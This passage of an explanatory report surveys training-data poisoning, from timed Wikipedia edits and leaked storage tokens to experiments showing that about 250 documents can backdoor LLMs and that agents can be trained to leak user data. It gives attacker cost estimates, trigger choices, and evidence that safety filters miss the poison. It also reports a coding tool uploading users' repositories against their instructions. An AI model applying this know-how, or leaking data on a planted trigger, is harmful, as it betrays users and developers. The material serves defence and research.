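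When they studied it in 2022, the English edition's copies started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The program went through the articles in a fixed order and at much the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start time of the new copy, which Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, announced live. The part in brackets is how long the program took to reach the article in the previous copy. If it took six hours then, it would probably take about six hours again. Most of the team's predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

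An attacker who edits too late misses the copy, and one who edits too early gives volunteers time to undo the change. Suppose the attacker edits each article at its predicted time plus an adjustment $a$. The team estimated the share of these edits that would end up in the copy as, in simplified notation,

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \bigl(1 - p_i(a)\bigr)\, m_i(a)$$

where $D$ is the set of articles, $p_i(a)$ is the probability that a volunteer undoes the edit before the program arrives, and $m_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 if it doesn't. They took the probabilities from 18 months of real edits, in which roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. With the best choice of $a$, the result was 6.5%. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. A smaller edition takes less time to copy,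 so its timing is easier to predict.

These percentages are estimates from Wikipedia's edit history. The team made no edits, to avoid harming the site, so they did not test whether a malicious edit would end up in a copy. An attacker could not realistically expect to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But an attacker might need to poison only a few articles, and could try again before the next copy is made.

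### What the maintainers changed

The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets (CC-3M, CC-12M and four LAION collections) then gained a cryptographic hash for each image. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Hashes protect people who download a dataset only if they check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, another collection of faces, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts the team examined for each dataset could verify them. Checking also shrinks the dataset. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the files from 2018. Website owners had probably resized or re-saved most of the rest, and a strict check would discard them all.

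Three datasets that came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes, among them Falcon RefinedWeb. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back long enough to apply moderators' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper does not report a change to the copying process. Its prices and download counts are from 2022 and 2023, so finding out how exposed the same datasets are today would require repeating the survey.

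### Links and keys in public code

Buying a domain gives an attacker control of files outside the developer's own storage, while a leaked link or key can open the storage itself. In June 2023, the security company Wiz found such a link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. It was in a public code repository belonging to Microsoft's AI research division. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the repository's instructions were to download image-recognition models through the link. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that gives anyone with the link certain permissions over files in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

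The researchers posted the link to share the models, but its token covered the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. The token permitted full control, so anyone with the link could overwrite and delete files as well as read them. The account looked private in its settings because Azure keeps no list of the tokens people create.

The link had been public since July 2020. Its access token was first set to expire on October 5, 2021, and on October 6 someone extended it to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it, so outsiders may have had write access for almost three years.

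Although Wiz's summary mentions training data, the files Microsoft meant to share were finished models. The most direct danger was that an attacker could have replaced a model and taken over the computers of people who downloaded it, because the models were in a format that can run code when loaded. The same permission would also have let an attacker poison any training data in the account.

Microsoft (2023) said that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but did not say whether anyone had altered a file. That may have been hard to establish, since Azure records the use of such tokens only if the owner has switched on logging for that account. Microsoft also disclosed that its scanner had found the link earlier and that the company had mistaken the alert for a false alarm. It fixed the cause of that mistake and widened the scanner's rules to catch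 any token with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) reports that the security company Lasso found 1,681 working Hugging Face access tokens exposed on GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023. The team searched both sites for text in the format of these tokens, then used Hugging Face's own service to check whether each token worked and what it allowed. Of the working tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to organisations' accounts.

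Some of those organisations published very popular models, such as Meta's Llama and EleutherAI's Pythia. To demonstrate write access, the team created a new model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. They also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Lanyado does not report changing any of these datasets, so the evidence for that access is the token's permissions. This is still strong evidence because the team had shown in Meta's account that such permissions worked.

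A change to one of these datasets would have come from the publisher's genuine account, so a developer who checked only the publisher's name would have noticed nothing. Developers training on an older snapshot would have been safe until they updated it.

Lasso told the owners afterwards, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens the same day. Hugging Face fixed a related flaw that let a type of token it had officially retired still read private models. Lanyado urged Hugging Face to scan for exposed tokens and cancel them, as GitHub did with its own.

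### Scans of cloud settings

Wiz and Lasso looked for individual mistakes, while the security company Tenable measured how common certain risky settings were. Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* reported that 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of training data, and 5% had at least one "overly permissive" bucket. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (March 2025) repeated these figures.

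The block is a second line of defence that keeps a bucket closed even if somebody writes a rule that would open it. A bucket without the block stays private until someone writes such a rule, so the larger figure does not mean that 14% of these organisations had left training data open to the public. The 5% figure seems closer to measuring real exposure, but a bucket can be overly permissive because too many people can read it. Neither figure measures how many buckets a stranger could write to. Both also count organisations, so a company with one careless setting among hundreds of buckets counts the same as a company whose only bucket is exposed.

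Tenable also found that 77% of organisations had notebooks in Google's Vertex AI (workspaces where engineers write and run training code) set up with a default service account that had more permissions than it needed. This result may matter more for poisoning than the previous one, because an intruder who takes over a notebook can act with that account's permissions, which may include writing to data the notebook never uses. The excess permissions come from Google's default and remain unless the customer changes it.

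Tenable sells products that find such faults, so it has some incentive to make them sound alarming. Its figures also describe settings from early 2025 or before, which customers may have tightened since.

### Hired attackers on training platforms

A scan can find a bad setting without showing what an intruder could do with it. IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their systems, has studied what intruders could do on the platforms where companies store data, train models and put them into service. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025) examines Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. It assumes that the attacker already has a valid login, perhaps from a phishing message or a key left in public code. Such an attacker could copy models and datasets, and the full white paper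 also covers poisoning the training data.

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on MLOps platforms, describes them as vulnerable to adversaries with valid credentials. This is accurate, but it may wrongly suggest that the platforms are at fault. They are meant to let data scientists change training data, and the weakness is in how companies protect their logins and how much access each login gives. The remedies listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities in MLOps Platforms* accordingly include multi-factor login, frequent key changes, least privilege and detailed audit logs. Hawkins and Thompson add that there were few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms.

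In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins then described seven kinds of attack that the team had carried out in authorised tests on clients, but doesn't say how many clients there were or how often the attacks failed. Several attacks began with an ordinary lapse, such as a plain-text password in a data scientist's notebook or an access token on a shared drive. In one case, the team changed a file in the client's code repository. The training system later fetched the new version and ran it, which gave the team control of a machine used for training.

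In two of the seven, the attackers replaced a trained model with one that ran their own program when loaded. None of the seven involved changing training samples, so they don't show that a client's data was open to poisoning in practice. But the permissions needed for one of them suggest that it could have been. To replace a model on Amazon's training platform, the attackers needed only read access to the platform and full access to the client's S3 storage, and full access would normally let them overwrite the datasets stored there too. An administrator who carefully restricted the training platform, but not the underlying storage, would have left both exposed.

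### Stores that fill up from users and staff

Some developers automatically collect possible training material from the people who use their products. In July 2026, a researcher known as Cerblab examined what xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was sending to the company. Cerblab found that the tool uploaded a user's entire code repository, including its history of past changes, to a storage bucket named "grok-code-session-traces". Gergely quotes the findings at length in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*.

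Cerblab established this by intercepting the tool's traffic. In one test, the researcher put a file with a unique marker in a repository and told the tool not to read any files. The tool uploaded the whole repository anyway, and Cerblab recovered the marked file from the captured data. In another test, with 12 gigabytes of random files, the storage service accepted more than 5 gigabytes before the recording ended. The conversation with the model was only 192 kilobytes, so the tool was sending far more than the model needed for its answer. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads.

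The bucket's name and that setting give reason to suspect that xAI was collecting code to train on. Cerblab said the tests proved only that xAI had received and stored the files. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that keeping some data helped with debugging and that xAI always respected users' privacy settings. No public evidence establishes whether any of these traces went into a training set.

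If xAI did train on the uploads, a poisoner would not have needed to break into anything. Anyone with an ordinary account could have opened a repository full of bad code in the tool, which would have uploaded it. The random files show that the service accepted meaningless data in bulk, though xAI could have filtered it out later. Cerblab did not report testing whether one user could change another's uploads, which would be a much more serious fault.

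The company first stopped the uploads with a remote switch, leaving the upload code in the tool. It then said it had turned off default data retention from July 12 and was deleting the coding data it had kept. On July 15 it published the tool's source code, so outsiders can look for similar behaviour.

Meta had a comparable problem a month earlier, with data about its own staff. In April 2026 it began recording US employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train AI agents, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. In June an employee filed an internal security report that sensitive data was exposed, according to Quartz (2026). The exposure covered employee data in 45,000 tables, according to a staff notice reported in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables included private conversations and performance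 information.

Meta rated the incident at the third-highest level of its severity scale and paused the programme. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), the company said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data. Slashdot's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that Meta did not intend to restart the programme until it was confident in its safeguards.

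The reports cover only employees' ability to read the tables, not whether they could also edit or delete them. Access was also limited to Meta's own workforce, although an outsider with one employee's login would have had it too. Employees could add data indirectly, since the programme recorded whatever they did at their computers. Some staff had petitioned against the programme, and a determined few could have spoiled their own recordings by working in strange ways, but there is no sign that anyone did.

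### An attack that Mitiga says it investigated

One account, *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline* by the security company Mitiga, updated in February 2026, describes an actual attack in which someone overwrote a customer's training data and used the resulting backdoor. If the account is accurate, an outsider could write to the data, did so, and changed a model.

The customer had a website where users uploaded documents for an AI system to summarise. The program behind it had a path traversal fault, described in the opening section, that let users influence where it stored their files. It also had permission to write to the bucket holding the company's training data, which it didn't need. The attacker uploaded a file whose name directed it into that bucket, where it replaced a production dataset.

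The company's pipeline retrained the model whenever a file in the bucket changed, so the upload started a training run without anyone having to approve the new version. Mitiga writes that the replacement dataset had wrong labels on a small share of records and included a rare combination of values that served as a trigger. Once the company deployed the retrained model, the attacker could submit inputs containing the trigger and get the answer they had chosen.

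The article's wording leaves some doubt about whether all of this happened. Mitiga calls it a "real-world attack scenario", but also says that its team investigated and responded to it, and that the chain of events comes directly from a live incident. Mitiga says it anonymised and generalised some details to protect the customer, but readers can't tell which ones.

Mitiga's account omits details needed to check it: the date of the attack, the number of altered records, an attack success rate, and how the attacker knew the dataset's name and format. Making a few subtle changes to a file normally requires a copy of the original, but Mitiga mentions only write permission. The attacker may have obtained a copy some other way, or this may be one of the parts that Mitiga simplified. No independent investigator or named customer has confirmed the incident, and Mitiga sells protection against attacks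 of this kind.

Each step is plausible. Path traversal is an old and common fault in websites, and excessive permissions are common too, judging by Tenable's figures. The affected model seems to have been a fairly small classifier, which a company might well retrain automatically. A developer of large language models would be unlikely to start a costly training run because one file had changed, so the case provides little evidence about how quickly poisoned data would reach such a model.

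Mitiga recommends several fixes, any of which could have interrupted the attack, such as giving the upload program access only to temporary storage and having the company check the dataset's signature before training on it. Mitiga also recommends keeping old versions of every file in a training bucket. That would not have stopped the overwrite, but investigators could have compared the original and altered datasets and counted the records the attacker had changed.

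## Experiments on how many poisoned samples are needed

Mitiga's account omits the number of altered records. A developer would need that number to judge how much harm could come through a small provider or an entry point left open for an afternoon. Researchers who poison their own models know the number because they insert the samples themselves. Their experiments usually start with the attacker's samples already in the training set and measure how many are needed to change the model.

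### From a percentage to a count

Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an influential example, in which Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, the large, general body of text it learns from first. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training meant to make the model helpful and safe. The simplest attack, which made the model useless when a trigger appeared, needed only 0.001%. If an attack always needs a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers can place.

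Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and ran each setup three times with different random choices.

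Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The attacker's aim was a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

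Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The team compared each model's continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, after they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents.

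The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a tiny part of the largest model's data:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens. The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not become clearly less effective.

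The team then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a checkpoint halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

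A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to unlearn what follows it. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything doesn't have this advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. Their results roughly fit

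$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. With those held fixed, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth divides the damage by $10^{a}$. Dilution therefore protects a model's general quality, even though it seems to do little against a backdoor.

### A provider that supplies 0.1% of the corpus

Suppose a provider supplies 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and an attacker controls what it delivers. If the attacker needs $k$ documents of $L$ tokens each, and the provider supplies a share $s$ of a corpus of $D$ tokens, the attacker has to corrupt this fraction of the delivery:

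$$f = \frac{kL}{sD}$$

Applying Souly and colleagues' figures, with $k = 250$, $L = 1{,}680$ and $s = 0.001$, gives the following:

| Model | Corpus | Provider's delivery | Fraction the attacker must corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | 3.5% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | 1.05% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | 0.3% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | 0.16% |

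For a 13-billion-parameter model, the provider delivers about 620 times as much text as the attack requires. Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the corpus, every token from this provider would have to be malicious, and any reviewer who opened a file would notice. Under the newer assumption, only about one in 620 of the provider's documents would be poisoned, if they are all about as long as the poisoned ones. The later section on auditing covers the odds that a spot check would find one.

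An entry point that accepts writes only briefly could still let in this much poisoned data. At the usual rate of about four characters per token, 420,000 tokens of English come to less than two megabytes, which takes seconds to upload. Closing the entry point after an hour would therefore limit data theft much more than it would limit a poisoning attack of this size.

The calculation is less certain for the largest models. Large models now generally train on more than ten trillion tokens, at least 38 times as much as the biggest corpus in the experiment. If 250 documents were still enough at ten trillion tokens, the attacker would need to corrupt only 0.004% of the data from a provider that supplies 0.1% of the corpus. But the experiment didn't test a corpus that large, and the required number of documents could start to rise somewhere between the two sizes.

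### Fine-tuning needs fewer samples

Specialist providers such as Mercor mostly supply data for the stages after pretraining, when a developer fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their poisoned examples paired a harmful request and a trigger with a helpful answer. For each one, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the finished model would still seem safe in ordinary tests.

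The amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, again made little difference. They fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned samples:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Solving the formula for an attack success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attacker needs only three or four more samples when there is a hundred times as much data. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one summarizes the runs and shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond them.

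Researchers poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to make the model respond to a trigger by answering in German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. An outside attacker usually can't know the learning rate and would have to add extra samples to be safe.

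The order of the data also affected the attack's success. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on the clean examples that followed eventually brought the attack success rate close to zero. Poisoned samples at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. They failed when the learning rate declined during training, because by then each example changed the model very little. Samples spread evenly through the run worked best.

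In the Pythia experiments, batches made up entirely of poisoned samples were an inefficient way to plant the backdoor. It took about four of them, or roughly 4,000 samples. The team suspects that a model needs many separate updates to learn the behaviour, and packing the samples together gives it fewer. Even if an attacker uploads every sample in one burst through a briefly open entry point, developers commonly shuffle their data before training, which spreads the samples across batches and helps the attacker.

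### Poisoned recordings of agents

*Malice in Agentland* tested AI agents that send a user's private information to an attacker's server, a more damaging behaviour than writing gibberish or German. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on traces of other agents, in one case serving customers of an online shop and in the other navigating websites.

They first poisoned the traces directly, as a hostile provider could. Adding 40 poisoned traces to the shop agent's 4,000 clean ones had no effect, and adding 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but adding 100 (2.5% of the clean data) gave 97%. The web agent learned from about 45,000 recorded steps. It first showed the behaviour with 225 poisoned steps, or 0.5%, and the attack success rate reached 99% with 454. Because the shop agent's rate rose so sharply between 80 and 100 samples, a developer who removed a quarter of the poison might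 stop the attack, if the attacker had added no more than necessary.

The trigger's wording strongly affected how often the attack worked. Natural-looking accessibility text, of the kind websites include for screen readers, worked 98% of the time at a 5% poison rate. A string of random-looking codes of similar length worked only 8% of the time. An attacker who picks a strange trigger to avoid setting it off by accident may therefore need far more poisoned samples.

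They then poisoned the environment instead. A stronger "teacher" model gathered the traces, and the attacker controlled something it encountered while doing so. In the shop, this was a tool whose output contained instructions to leak the customer's details, and on the web it was hidden text in a page. When the teacher obeyed, the resulting trace became training data for the agent. Poisoned traces made up 5% of the shop data (200 traces) and 2.3% of the web data (1,242 steps). After training, the shop agent leaked data in every test and the web agent in 92% of tests.

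The trigger in these tests was the malicious instruction itself, so an agent might have obeyed it without any poisoned training. Before that training, the models already obeyed 17% of the time in the shop tests and 41% in the web tests. The training accounts for the increase above those rates. It made an existing weakness much worse, which is a more modest result than creating a new behaviour.

The researchers ran four safety filter models over the data to test whether they would catch the poisoned samples before training. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of poisoned samples that the filter flagged, and the second is the percentage of clean samples that it flagged by mistake.

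| Screening model | Web, direct | Shop, direct | Web, environment | Shop, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3-Guard 8B | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

Most of these results are close to useless. At AprielGuard's rates for direct poisoning on the web, a developer with 454 poisoned steps and 45,000 clean ones would catch about 14 of the poisoned steps and discard about 280 of the clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data because of the addresses and credit card numbers that shop customers naturally mention.

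The one good result was on the poisoned web environment, where AprielGuard detected 69% of the poisoned steps with no false alarms. Filtering those out would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned steps. The researchers consider this enough for an attack, because 225 steps had some effect in the direct test. But the behaviour barely appeared at 225 steps, and that test used a different trigger, so filtering might have weakened this attack considerably. Retraining on the filtered data would show whether it did.

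These filters look for harmful content in general, so a check designed for this kind of data might do better. Every successful leak in the experiment sent information to an address the attacker chose. A developer who listed every outside address in a provider's traces, and asked about each unfamiliar one, might find the attack without any AI model. A careful attacker could try to avoid detection by using a service that appears in many legitimate traces.

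### Different providers at different stages

Developers often use one provider for example answers and another for preference selection. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an attacker compromises one or both. The experiments used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attacker changed some of the refusals into helpful answers and added the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to the corresponding requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

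The second stage used pairs of answers in which the preferred one was labelled. The researchers tried two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. The other method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model with an algorithm called PPO. To poison either method, the attacker swapped the labels on pairs whose prompt contained the trigger.

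When only the first stage was poisoned, clean preference data brought the attack success rate close to zero with both methods. When both stages were poisoned, the backdoor came back. These are the results with DPO for the smallest model:

| Refusals poisoned in first stage | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
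| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed total of 1.5% poisoned data between the two stages than by using it all in one. However, the gain over poisoning only the preference pairs is small, and the total isn't really fixed, because the two percentages refer to different datasets. In the first stage, 0.5% is only about 22 examples. The more practical lesson may be that a few poisoned samples in an early delivery can reduce the number needed for a later attack.

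With PPO, swapping 5% of the labels had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of the poisoned refusals. Together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. A developer who tested each provider's data separately could therefore find both datasets harmless and still train a compromised model.

If a developer uses a different provider at each stage, the risk depends largely on whether the same attacker reaches both. When the researchers gave each stage its own attacker and trigger, neither attack strengthened the other much. With DPO, the later trigger had a large effect and the earlier one a small effect. With PPO, both had little effect. Separate providers therefore offer some protection, because an intruder at one controls only part of the process. That protection is weaker if both providers use the same software, since an attack like the one on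 LiteLLM can reach many companies at once, and it disappears if one company supplies both kinds of data.

Later clean training also failed to remove the backdoor in *Malice in Agentland*, which further trained a poisoned shop agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing each one. The agent completed more tasks, but the attack success rate stayed at about 99.7%. This result probably differs from Sanderson and colleagues' because the later training rewarded different things. Their clean preference data trained the model to avoid harmful answers, the behaviour the backdoor produced. The shop agent could leak a customer's details and still complete the task, so nothing in its reward discouraged the leak.

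### False facts and biased judgements

A poisoner may want to change what a model tells everyone, without a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, reported that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

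Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost about $5 to generate, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. If a provider supplied 0.1% of that corpus, or 100 million tokens, an attacker would have to corrupt 1% of its delivery to match this. The experiment measured a modest change in ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor is a nearly certain response to a trigger, so it isn't a second confirmation of the 250-document result.

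Graf and colleagues needed about as much poison to plant a company bias in their models as Souly's team used. They trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 52 billion tokens. At their lowest poison rate, 0.001%, roughly 520,000 of those tokens were poison. The resulting model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were trained on clean instructions, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

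Some experiments with realistic targets are weaker evidence than they look. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to a set of 1,000 ordinary ones. Both poisoned models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test, but the models trained on clean data also dismissed 20% and 71% of them.

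The poisoned models may also have stopped detecting threats altogether, without learning anything specific about Alice. Both scored 82.7% on the ordinary test alerts, in a dataset where 85% of the alerts were benign. One of the original models had scored 17.3% before any training, and the two scores add up to 100%. We would expect this if the original model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign.

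### From test models to deployed ones

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to teach, because the model doesn't have to understand the request or choose an action, and any nonsense counts as success. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a harder target, a backdoor that makes an agent take a malicious action. The pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters included 250 poisoned documents, and the models were tested after further training. In five such runs with different sizes and triggers, the attack success rate was zero, even when each model had 32 attempts at a test.

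This result limits how far the number 250 applies, but it doesn't refute the original experiment. The poison rates suggest that the newer experiment's poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained around a ninth as much text as 250 of the original's. Each run also used a single random seed, and the attack had to keep working through several further stages of training.

Souly's team did not claim that their backdoors would survive later training in a real product. All their poisoned versions of Pythia started with near-perfect attack success, but the rate slowly fell when they trained the model on only clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They then imitated safety training by showing models German questions with English answers. This brought Pythia's attack success rate close to zero, and 100 such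 examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5-turbo's below 30%. The developer in this test knew which behaviour to correct, but a real victim usually would not.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Malice in Agentland*, a 5% poison rate gave an attack success rate of 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Sanderson and colleagues also found the smallest model hardest to poison through PPO. But in Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models tended to lose more of the attacker's bias during instruction training. Larger models may both learn a backdoor more readily and respond better to correction, and it's hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a model many times the size of any of these.

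Most of the experiments also placed the samples straight into the training set. An intake check would probably catch gibberish, since almost nothing a provider should deliver looks like it. Some developers have an AI model rewrite collected text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this step removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims they tested. Their filters would also make the open web harder to use for an attack. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final corpus would have to post on about 190,000 pages.

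A provider's samples face fewer obstacles, particularly if they look like good work. In *Malice in Agentland*, the poisoned recordings of web tasks had to pass two AI models, one that identified the task in each recording and one that discarded low-quality recordings. Enough got through to train the finished agent to leak data in 92% of tests. Both models judged whether a recording showed a sensible attempt at a task, which it can do even if it also contains a leak.

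## Theory of learning when some data providers are corrupt

These experiments tested particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Theorists instead ask what a training method can guarantee against any attacker with a given amount of control. The guarantee depends heavily on how that control is distributed. An intruder at one provider may control all of that provider's data but no one else's, whereas the older theory treats the training data as a single pool in which any sample may be malicious.

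### The limit for a single pool

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a program that learns to sort inputs into two classes from labelled examples. Each example comes from the attacker with probability $\eta$ and from an honest source otherwise. The attacker knows the right answers and can choose both the input and its label. Kearns and Li proved that a method can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ only if

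$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short proof that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a model is learning to label database scripts as safe or unsafe from 1,100 examples, of which 1,000 are honest. Of the honest examples, 10%, or 100, are scripts that copy data to an outside service, all with the correct label. An attacker supplies the other 100 examples, all of them copying scripts with the wrong label. The developer doesn't know in advance which label copying scripts should have, and with 100 examples for each label, can't tell which are honest. If the developer guesses wrong, the model will mislabel 10% of ordinary inputs.

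The attacker supplies 100 of the 1,100 examples, or about 9.1%, which equals $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for an error of 10%. A thousand times as much data would not help the developer, who would then have 100,000 examples on each side.

The developer can do somewhat better by letting the model answer at random on the disputed scripts, since it will then be wrong on only half of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) generalizes this idea into a method that lowers the lowest achievable error from about $\eta/(1-\eta)$ to half that. Earlier work had shown that no method can go lower.

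### Comparing providers with one another

The developer in this example had no information about where the samples came from. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) showed that this information can remove the limit. In the paper's setting, $N$ providers each deliver $m$ samples, and an attacker controls a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the providers. The attacker knows the honest deliveries and the training method, and can replace everything the controlled providers deliver. The honest providers all draw their samples independently from the same distribution.

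Their method compares every pair of providers by looking for the candidate model on which the two disagree most:

$$d(S_i,S_j)=\sup_h\left|\hat R_i(h)-\hat R_j(h)\right|$$

Here $\hat R_i(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ on provider $i$'s samples. If some model has a 2% error rate on one provider's scripts and 40% on another's, the two datasets are far apart. The method keeps each provider whose data is close to that of at least half of the others, and trains on their combined data.

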